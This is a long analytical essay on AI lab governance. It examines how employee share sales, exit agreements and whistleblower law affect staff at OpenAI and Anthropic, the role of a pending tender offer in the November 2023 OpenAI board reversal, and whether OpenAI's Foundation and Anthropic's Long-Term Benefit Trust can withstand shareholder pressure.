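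After the first article, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, although the leaked documents included some he had signed. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit documents and released former employees from the ban, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

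In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares in earlier tender offers while limiting some former employees to $2 million. The company then promised both groups the same limit, but current employees still had priority in the next tender offer that winter. Fortune (2024) reported that every eligible current employee could sell the full $10 million, while former employees were sure of only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell. SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of the $2 billion in shares eligible for sale, so this priority could have reduced how much former employees were able to sell.

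Equal access to share sales would be the most useful remedy, because people could leave and criticise the lab without giving up their chance to sell. It needs to cover both the limit per person and the order in which the lab fills requests. A promise in the equity contract would also protect people better than a policy that managers can change before the next sale. However, current staff could sell less whenever a sale was oversubscribed, and a lab might dislike helping people who had left for a rival.

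Anthropic's agreements were milder. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had never tied vested equity to a ban on criticism, but had included such bans in some severance agreements. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's listing has since reduced its power over who can sell, because former employees can sell on Nasdaq without an invitation once their lock-up ends. OpenAI will keep that power at least until it lists.

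### The right to warn, and what the law protects

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter's signatories asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing critics by withholding vested financial benefits. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and for staff to be free to go public without retaliation if that failed. They argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI did not yet involve breaking the law.

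California's SB 53 has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports, and large developers must provide an internal channel for making them anonymously.

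However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may fall outside it. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but the law does not give them a right to go to the press.

Federal securities law helps in a different set of cases, because an SEC rule forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had broken this rule, partly by making staff give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to report.

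The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives employees of listed companies further protection against retaliation if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's listing extended this protection to its staff. An employee who believes the company has lied to investors about its safety tests may therefore be protected for reporting it, while one who thinks the tests are honestly described but inadequate may not be. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect people who report serious dangers from AI even when no law has been broken.

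Whistleblower laws protect employees better against dismissal than against limits on share sales. An employee who is fired after reporting a danger has a clear event to challenge in court. A former employee who can sell only $2 million of shares instead of $10 million would have to prove that the lab set the lower limit as retaliation, which would be difficult if the same limit applied to everyone who had left.

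### Do people leave or give money away after they sell?

Selling shares could plausibly give safety staff more independence. Someone with a few million dollars in the bank can resign in protest, work for a nonprofit or speak to a regulator without worrying about their next salary. The evidence for this effect at AI labs is thin, and there seem to be no published figures comparing departures before and after a tender offer.

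Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) provides some indirect evidence from ordinary technology companies. It compares American companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave the companies that went public. The chance to sell their shares may be one reason, but going public also changes much else about a company, including how its managers choose projects.

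The wave of departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 followed a tender offer that closed early that year. The timing fits the hopeful view that money from share sales frees employees to resign over safety concerns, but the people who left gave other reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling future systems, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. He soon joined Anthropic, so he had little need of savings to support himself. Kokotajlo left while expecting to lose most of his wealth. Conviction seems to explain these cases better than cash, although people who could not afford to resign would not appear among them.

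Some former employees started organisations. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, founded an institute that promotes independent safety audits of AI labs. The institute says its donors include current and former lab employees. Their shares may well have paid for some of those gifts.

Staff also speak out while they still own shares, so large stakes evidently do not silence everyone. *IPO前再套现* (李), a Chinese report on OpenAI's August tender offer, links to news that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had called on the United States to control the pace of AI development in late July, a few months before Anthropic listed. Employees may also find it easier to support a slowdown that applies to every lab, because their own company would not fall behind its rivals.

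There is somewhat more evidence of charitable giving. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that many OpenAI employees moved remaining shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and distribute the money later, on the donor's advice. The article does not report how much they gave or to which causes. In early job advertisements, Anthropic offered to donate three shares for each one an employee gave to charity, up to half of the employee's grant. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Fore estimates could exceed $100 billion.

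Giving shares away affects incentives much as selling them does, because the donor no longer loses personally when the price falls. A pledge to give has a weaker effect, because until the founders transfer their shares, a lower price reduces what they can give. Someone who hopes to spend $10 billion on preventing disease may care about that as much as about personal wealth, and could sincerely believe that a higher valuation saves lives.

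Donated shares could also give charities a financial interest in a lab's success. If a safety organisation keeps $50 million of Anthropic stock and publishes a report that lowers the price by 10%, it loses $5 million of its budget. It can avoid this conflict by selling the shares as soon as it is allowed to.

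## Did a pending share sale help reverse OpenAI's board in November 2023?

The pending share sale probably helped, though the board might well have given in without it. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's staff were weeks away from a chance to sell some of their shares. The sale's lead buyer wanted Altman back. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. But staff had far more to lose from the company's collapse than from a cancelled sale, and many had reasons for threatening to leave that had little to do with money.

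### Five days in November

The venture firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, possibly more, at a valuation of $86 billion. The previous tender offer, in April, had valued the company at $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Reuters reported in *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) that the new offer was in its final stages and could be completed in December.

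At noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman he was fired and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. Within hours, Brockman, the head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers resigned from the company. GeekWire, which read more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

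By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares told The Information that they expected no sale or a lower price (*OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). That night the sale "appeared safe" again because staff were working to bring Altman back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to support him.

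On Sunday the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic during the crisis, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the later trial for The Verge.

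On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter warning that they might move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead with the purchase, assuming Altman would return, but had not yet sent the money. Some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero, apparently to pressure the board. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the directors were still ready to find out whether staff would really quit.

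On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined Microsoft. Altman and Microsoft's executives texted that day about who should join OpenAI's board. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, as GeekWire reported from his testimony. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return, with a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

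The share sale was set to go ahead again as soon as Altman returned, according to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. HRKatha reported that staff got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell. The sale closed early that year.

### What staff stood to lose

OpenAI's employees held profit participation units rather than shares. The company had no profits to divide yet, so a unit was worth whatever the next buyer would pay. According to Fortune, staff had also accepted that OpenAI's charter took priority over their financial stake. This did little to help the board, because staff accused the directors in their letter of undermining the mission.

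If the buyers had spent $1 billion buying equally from all 770 employees, each employee would have received about $1.3 million before tax. The real amounts must have varied a great deal, because recent hires had little to sell, and former employees and other investors could sell too.

Employees' units were worth much more than the $1 billion sale. During the crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units, according to Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The sale was 4% of the lower figure, which averages $32 million per employee. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, compares Lightcap's figures with a company valuation of $29 billion, which would mean that staff owned almost all of OpenAI.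 The tender offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which would put the employees' share at 29%. That is easier to believe because Microsoft had a right to 49% of the profits.

The mean is a poor guide to a typical holder's stake. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that key employees' units would be worth more than $10 million, so most people probably had less. The table assumes an employee who held $5 million in units at the tender price and planned to sell a fifth of them.

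| What happens | Cash from the sale | Value of what remains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale closes at $86 billion | $1 million | $4 million | none |
| Sale closes at April's $29 billion | $340,000 | $1.35 million | $3.3 million |
| No sale, but the valuation holds | nothing | $5 million | none on paper |
| OpenAI collapses | nothing | nothing | $5 million |
| OpenAI collapses and Microsoft matches everything | nothing | up to $5 million, probably over several years | mainly delay |

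Losing the sale would have delayed this employee's access to $1 million, while losing the company would have permanently cost them $5 million. If OpenAI survived, the employee might even have gained from a cancelled sale, though nobody could count on that in November 2023. The late-2024 tender offer valued OpenAI at $157 billion, so, ignoring dilution, the units that would have fetched $1 million in the cancelled sale would have fetched $1.8 million.

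### Did staff sign for the money?

The pending share sale surely influenced some OpenAI employees, at least in part. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, so staff could see what his absence might cost them. A few weeks later, DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarised a Business Insider report in which current and former employees admitted that they had not wanted to work for Microsoft. They disliked its culture and expected to lose money by missing the sale. These second-hand accounts come from a few people, but they are the most direct evidence that the sale affected what staff did.

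Loyalty to Altman explains the first resignations better than the share sale does. Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers left on Friday, before the press had reported any doubt about the sale. Their resignations made OpenAI less likely to stay valuable, so money is an unlikely motive. That weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

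The board also gave staff little reason to set aside that loyalty. Fortune (2026) reports that the former director Helen Toner, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, described "a pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. This serious charge was hard to explain in a short announcement, and the directors barely tried. The former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Employees who had heard a good reason for the dismissal might have accepted a financial loss, but without one, even a modest loss was a reason to sign.

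The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The summary is much weaker evidence about why staff rebelled than about why the directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI never published a full report. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake", arguing that it looked only for narrow, possibly criminal wrongdoing.

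Even some people who had doubts about Altman backed his return because they feared OpenAI would collapse. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for highly capable AI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed the staff letter because she expected employees to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care less about safety. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He also had a large financial reason to want it to survive, since he held about $4 billion in vested units, but he held the same units when he helped start the effort to remove Altman.

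Pressure from colleagues must also account for some of the signatures. Staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position, and people who hesitated to sign got pleading calls and messages. Signing didn't commit anyone to leaving, since the letter said only that employees might leave. Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* soon reported more than 730 names. Once most of the company had signed, an employee who held out would hardly have weakened the threat but could have faced awkward conversations with colleagues.

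People signed the same letter whatever their motive, so the number of signatures doesn't show why they signed. A list of when each person signed, how many units they held and whether they could sell them would help a great deal, but nobody has published one. If people with nothing to sell signed as quickly as people expecting millions, the sale probably mattered little.

### Why the board believed the threat

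The financial explanation is strange because, if staff wanted to protect the value of their units, carrying out their threat to leave would have destroyed it. The employee with $5 million in units would have had to give up most of that to punish the board, so the directors could reasonably have expected many people to stay.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board and made the threat of a mass departure much more credible, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). If Microsoft replaced the units in full, staff who left would mainly lose time and have a less attractive employer. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding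 Altman's reinstatement.

The promise of matching pay cannot have caused most of the signatures, because Scott made it publicly on Tuesday, after more than 700 people had signed. On Monday, the signers had been assured of jobs at Microsoft but could only guess at the terms. SemiAnalysis guessed that Microsoft would replace key employees' units with its own stock, vesting over several years, and others may have expected the same. But the promise did make it harder for the board to wait for employees to change their minds.

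The sale gave staff a reason to want OpenAI back as it had been the week before, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave otherwise believable. If the employees who spoke to Business Insider were typical, much of that threat was a bluff. It was reasonable for the directors to consider refusing the staff's demands, but if they had misjudged the threat, they could have lost most of the company.

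### Would the board have held out without the sale?

If Thrive's purchase had closed in October, the board's decision to fire Sam Altman probably still would not have lasted long. Staff would have had up to $1 billion in cash, but they would still have held units worth tens of billions, with an offer from Microsoft and no proper explanation from the board. Some would have felt freer to ignore the letter calling for the board to resign, but probably not hundreds.

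The pending sale added a date, a price and a buyer who could withdraw. OpenAI's investors had very little formal power. Those who bought in the April tender offer got a share of future profits but no control, Fortune reported, and they could not vote the directors out. But Thrive, the buyer in the pending sale, could withhold money it had not yet paid. SoftBank had attached new voting rules to its purchase of Uber shares, while Thrive's condition concerned only who ran the company. Employees who wanted to be paid for their shares had a strong reason to press the board to meet that condition.

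If the problem can wait, a board could delay dismissing a chief executive until a pending tender offer closes. That would remove the most immediate financial pressure, but OpenAI's directors would still have faced employees' larger fear that their units would become worthless. The episode is good evidence that a board with full legal power can lose to staff who are able to leave together, but so much else happened in those five days that it is only weak evidence that a share sale alone could have the same effect.

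### Did the directors defeat their own purpose?

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies bodies that can overrule investors, said in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that the directors who tried to remove Sam Altman "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman is still in charge, and the directors who cared about safety are gone, as are leading researchers who worried about it. Fried concludes that the attempt seems to have harmed safety overall, though he allows that the directors may not have been wrong to act.

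This fairly describes what happened to the board, but Fried compares the outcome with the situation before the dismissal, which may not have lasted. In deposition extracts Heath published, Toner said Altman had dragged his feet over adding a safety expert to the board and had contributed significantly to a deadlock. In April 2023 he had also suggested that D'Angelo leave the board, for reasons Toner thought were an excuse. If Toner is right, the directors might have slowly lost their majority anyway, without any public argument about Altman's honesty.

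The researchers' departures are also a loss to OpenAI more than to safety as a whole. Jan Leike, for example, went to work at Anthropic. The directors failed in large part because they gave staff almost no explanation and warned the largest investor only a few minutes ahead. Fried's judgement is convincing about OpenAI's board, where the directors lost most of what they were trying to protect, but it is much less certain that doing nothing would have protected it.

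## Can structures that protect a lab's mission withstand its shareholders?

Outside shareholders have almost no legal way to remove the body that protects the mission at OpenAI or Anthropic, however many shares they buy. These bodies are more vulnerable to pressure from investors whose new money the lab needs, and from founders and employees, who own much of the company and are hard to replace. At Anthropic, founders and employees may also have the legal power to overrule the trust that protects its mission.

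### How resale could weaken a guardian

Resale replaces investors who knew the company was unusual with investors who may not care about its mission. An investor who backed Anthropic in 2021 chose a small company that talked mostly about safety, while someone who bought those shares in 2026 may have wanted only a part of its fast-growing revenue. The buyer accepts the same legal terms as the seller but is probably more willing to see them changed.

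Higher share prices also increase how much money shareholders can lose from a guardian's decisions. If blocking a release cuts a lab's value by 10%, shareholders lose $10 billion at a lab worth $100 billion and $100 billion at one worth $1 trillion. Shareholders facing the larger loss can justify spending far more on lawyers and lobbying to prevent the guardian from blocking another release.

The price each shareholder originally paid matters less. Suppose one investor paid $10 a share and another paid $100, and the guardian's decision cuts the price from $100 to $70. Both lose $30 a share, but the first investor's shares are still worth seven times what they cost. The second will probably complain more loudly, and may be a fund manager who has to report a 30% loss to clients.

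Shares can also carry votes, which a determined buyer can accumulate. A private lab can refuse a buyer it distrusts, but once it is listed it can't choose its shareholders. If it wants to protect a body that guards its mission, it then has to limit the rights that shares carry.

### OpenAI's guardian

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and put the mission ahead of returns, so it could dismiss Altman in 2023 without asking the investors.

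A cap on returns makes shares harder to resell as a company grows. Someone who invested $10 million under OpenAI's 100-fold cap could never receive more than $1 billion. A buyer who paid $800 million for that stake could gain at most 25%, however valuable OpenAI became. Holders who hoped to sell at a high price therefore had a reason to want the cap removed.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and no caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the Foundation appoints every director of the PBC and can veto certain major transactions and any change to the company's purpose. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto the company's actions on safety and security. On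 those matters, the PBC's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

Some of these protections exist because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on them. They oversee the nonprofit's charitable assets, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose the restructuring. They required that the Foundation keep control of the PBC's board and that its safety committee keep the power to stop a model's release. OpenAI must also tell them in advance about major governance changes. Shareholders can't buy out the attorneys general, but Fried and Reiter warn that these officials may lack the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the mission.

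Buying shares gives an investor little power over the Foundation. Holders of two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. Two-thirds of those shares is about 49% of the company, worth roughly $420 billion at OpenAI's August 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

A lawsuit would probably fail too. Under Delaware's PBC law, a court accepts a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest if a sensible person could have approved it. While a PBC is private, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, about $17 billion of shares at OpenAI, can sue over how its directors balance profit and mission. Once a PBC lists, $2 million of shares is enough. Many more investors could then sue, including those who think the directors are neglecting the mission,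 but they would face the same test.

The Foundation has its own reason to care about OpenAI's share price. Its 26% stake is worth about $220 billion at the August valuation, so a safety decision that cut the price by 10% would leave it with about $22 billion less to give to charity. Fried and Reiter think this could make directors less willing to sacrifice profit, since the directors also decide which causes receive the money.

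The directors charged with protecting OpenAI's mission will probably not provoke another crisis soon. OpenAI presumably chose them partly because it expected them to behave differently than their predecessors. Rivals have also caught up, so holding OpenAI back would now protect the public less, and engineers could take a cancelled project to another company.

### Did investors push OpenAI to restructure?

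Investors who supplied new money could put pressure on OpenAI to restructure. Those who joined its October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion round, could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

These terms probably explain why the caps disappeared when they did, but they did not end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. Investors got shares with unlimited returns, but the nonprofit still appoints the board.

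People who bought existing shares seem to have mattered less. The buyers in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer paid staff a few weeks before the restructuring was complete, so the sale did not depend on it. They may have agreed to a high price because they expected the caps to be removed, which would have given staff a reason to welcome the change. But they had less power over OpenAI than SoftBank did. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, whom Fried and Reiter cite, warns that investors who pay in stages can use the next payment to push a company away from safety. Someone who buys shares from an employee pays the employee once, and so has no later payment to withhold from the company.

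### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic gave up control over who owns its shares when it listed, so it relies on limiting shareholders' votes. It describes five classes of common stock in its registration statement.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
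| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. A founder keeps a say in how to use the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their own shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A founder could therefore lose nearly all financial interest in the share price and still have the same power over the company.

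The founders' control can fail in two ways. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a dispute between founders could let other shareholders decide. The share also lapses if the company that holds it goes 90 days with fewer than three of the founders in it. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, guesses that this could happen in five years or in thirty.

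The trust's Class T share never expires, and its trustees appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew. But they have less power than OpenAI's guardians. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence a model's release mainly by choosing the directors who supervise the managers. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval, so the trust may have a free choice over only three of the board's seven seats.

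The trust also has not always filled its board seats. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by other shareholders, and one empty trust seat in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Until the trust filled that seat, the directors it had chosen could not outvote the others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

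### How trading changes the votes

Class N shares have no votes while Amazon or Google owns them, but they generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so trading can increase the number of votes.

Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google's at 13.4%. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares into a charitable fund. Lichtenberg estimates that this is about 5% of the company and Vonk 6.5%, probably because they count the total number of shares differently. Together with the shares that other suppliers bought alongside the IPO, these holdings come to about 4.7 billion Class N shares, which leaves roughly 8.5 billion in Class A. The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, and IPO buyers got 1.127 billion.

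The table shows how the general vote would change if Amazon sold its whole stake, and if the Class F share then lapsed. The figures are approximate, and those for the founders may be slightly high because some of their shares may still be options.

| Holder | Now | After Amazon sells | After Class F also lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' Class F share | 50.1% | 50.1% | – |
| Founders' Class A shares | 10% | 8% | 16% |
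| Buyers in the IPO | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Buyers of Amazon's stake | – | 9% | 18% |
| Other Class A holders | 33% | 27% | 55% |

An investor who bought all the shares Amazon holds at the IPO price would spend about $158 billion and get 9% of the general vote. This would reduce other Class A holders' share of the vote. The founders would still have a majority, and the investor could not be sure of electing even one director.

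The new votes would matter much more after the Class F share lapsed. Someone with more than half of the Class A shares could then elect three directors. Buying that many shares would cost over $430 billion at the IPO price, though a smaller stake would be enough if many other holders didn't vote. The trust's four directors could still outvote those three, so a hostile buyer could control the board only if the trust lost its power.

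### Who can end the trust?

The founders and employees probably can if they act together, but outside shareholders can't do it alone while the Class F share exists.

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who advised on the trust, called this a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They wrote that the required majority would grow over time because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful.

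To find the size of the stockholder majority needed to change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Stein-Perlman (2024) obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Changing the charter's clauses about the trust required approval by stockholders and by at least 75% of the board. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that from November 2024 stockholders could give that approval with 85% of the voting power, or by another route that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Press reports before the listing also gave the 85% figure.

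The charter has since changed. The version that loops examined in October 2026 had no clause letting shareholders override the trust, so loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Mowshowitz later read the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. This would fit the purpose of Class E shares, which Popular AI says give employees a vote on specified protections.

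If the 85% rule still applied to the general vote, the founders would need other shareholders' help to end the trust. They have about 60% of the vote, counting their Class A shares, so they would need another 25 percentage points, which is more than three-fifths of the roughly 40% that other shareholders hold. Those shareholders couldn't reach 85% without the founders either. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders don't need outside investors, and the employees' vote becomes the trust's main protection.

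In that case, trading in Anthropic's shares would help the trust in one respect. If the trust's directors blocked a product and the share price fell 30% from the IPO price, employees' stock awards would lose about $70 billion, or $13 million per employee on average. Employees who had already sold most of their stock would have less reason to vote against the trust, and the buyers could do little about their losses.

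Shareholders can still make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. At $83 a share, the company can raise $100 billion by issuing 1.2 billion shares. If a decision by the trust's directors cut the price by 30%, it would have to issue 1.7 billion. Anthropic is under less pressure to raise money than it was before the listing. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the IPO, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the accompanying private sale. Its contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. But its total commitments are about $900 billion, so it will probably need investors again.

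Some suppliers also have influence through their contracts. AMD, for instance, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as the lab received and installed AMD's chips. Google had promised conditional financing, of which $10 billion remained after the IPO. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights their shares do not, but finds no evidence that they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

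### The Ben & Jerry's case

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that took money from profit-seeking investors while giving self-appointed guardians the power to override those investors for a mission that could sharply conflict with profit. The three are OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let the ice cream maker keep a separate board. Independent directors controlled that board and chose their own successors. They could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

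In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and an activist investor became involved. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the board's decision hurt Unilever's shareholders and led to the outcome it was meant to prevent.

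Fried and Reiter call the risk of this double failure "Ben & Jerry's risk", and they think OpenAI's directors encountered it when they dismissed Altman. They mainly conclude that a guardian who answers to no one can do too much. Earlier critics had mostly worried that guardians would do too little.

Unilever got around the independent directors without dismissing them, by giving another company what it needed to carry on the business. A lab's owners could try something similar by selling its models to a company with no guardian. OpenAI's Foundation can veto certain major transactions, which should make this difficult. Under the charter Fried and Reiter examined, Anthropic's trust was entitled only to five days' notice of some large deals, so to block a sale it would have to rely on the directors it had elected.

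Trusts and foundations have long controlled some companies with outside shareholders. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes at The Hershey Company, an American chocolate maker, and a foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Investors trade both companies' shares every day without threatening that control. But the Hershey Trust needs the company's profits to fund a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs profits to fund medical research and other causes. Fried and Reiter therefore see little reason to expect OpenAI's guardians and investors to get along as well, since the guardians may have to turn down profitable projects.

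### Does an override make a guardian safer or useless?

Fried and Reiter argue that a guardian is less likely to cause a disaster if investors can remove it. They call Anthropic's failsafe a "kill switch" and expect it to discourage the trust's directors from decisions that a large majority of shareholders would find unreasonable. They doubt investors would use it if humanity were really in danger. Even investors who wanted to use it might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

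*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) argues that the trust may have no real independence if stockholders can overrule, change or abolish it, and that outsiders cannot judge how independent it is without knowing the terms. Stein-Perlman was slightly reassured after reading the charter, because once the trust had elected most of the board, the directors it elected could block changes to the charter. He still worried about what the unpublished trust agreement might allow.

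Letting shareholders override a lab's guardian can be dangerous because an investor can profit from removing it, and the potential gain grows with the profit the guardian gives up for safety. Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100 until its guardian blocks a risky but profitable model, and the price falls to $70. An activist buys shares at $70, persuades enough other holders to remove the guardian, and sells when the price returns to $100, for a gain of 43%.

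Shareholders who expect this scheme to succeed will refuse to sell for $70, so the activist would have to buy quietly or pay close to $100. At Anthropic, the Class F share would leave the activist with too few votes. But founders and employees already own shares that would rise if they removed the trust, so they wouldn't need to buy any.

Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, five months before Anthropic filed its prospectus. They treated the override as something investors could use, but noted that the founders' shares might make it difficult. The Class F share increased the founders' power to block the override, whereas they had presumed an IPO would reduce it. The override now seems to protect outside investors much less than Fried and Reiter supposed, and it gives the founders more influence over the trust.

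The case for an override also rests on very few companies. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had no override and suffered public crises, while Anthropic had one and hasn't had a crisis. But Anthropic's trust was less than three years old when the paper appeared, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement had lasted about 20 years before it broke down. Fried and Reiter admit they do not know why Anthropic had avoided a crisis. A trust that never clashes with investors might have chosen good directors, or its directors might have avoided any decision that could get them removed.

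Anthropic's IPO does little to settle the argument. Investors paid more than the company first proposed, so the trust evidently did not deter them. They may have expected it to act sensibly, or never to risk costing them much money. They are also used to having little say, since 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

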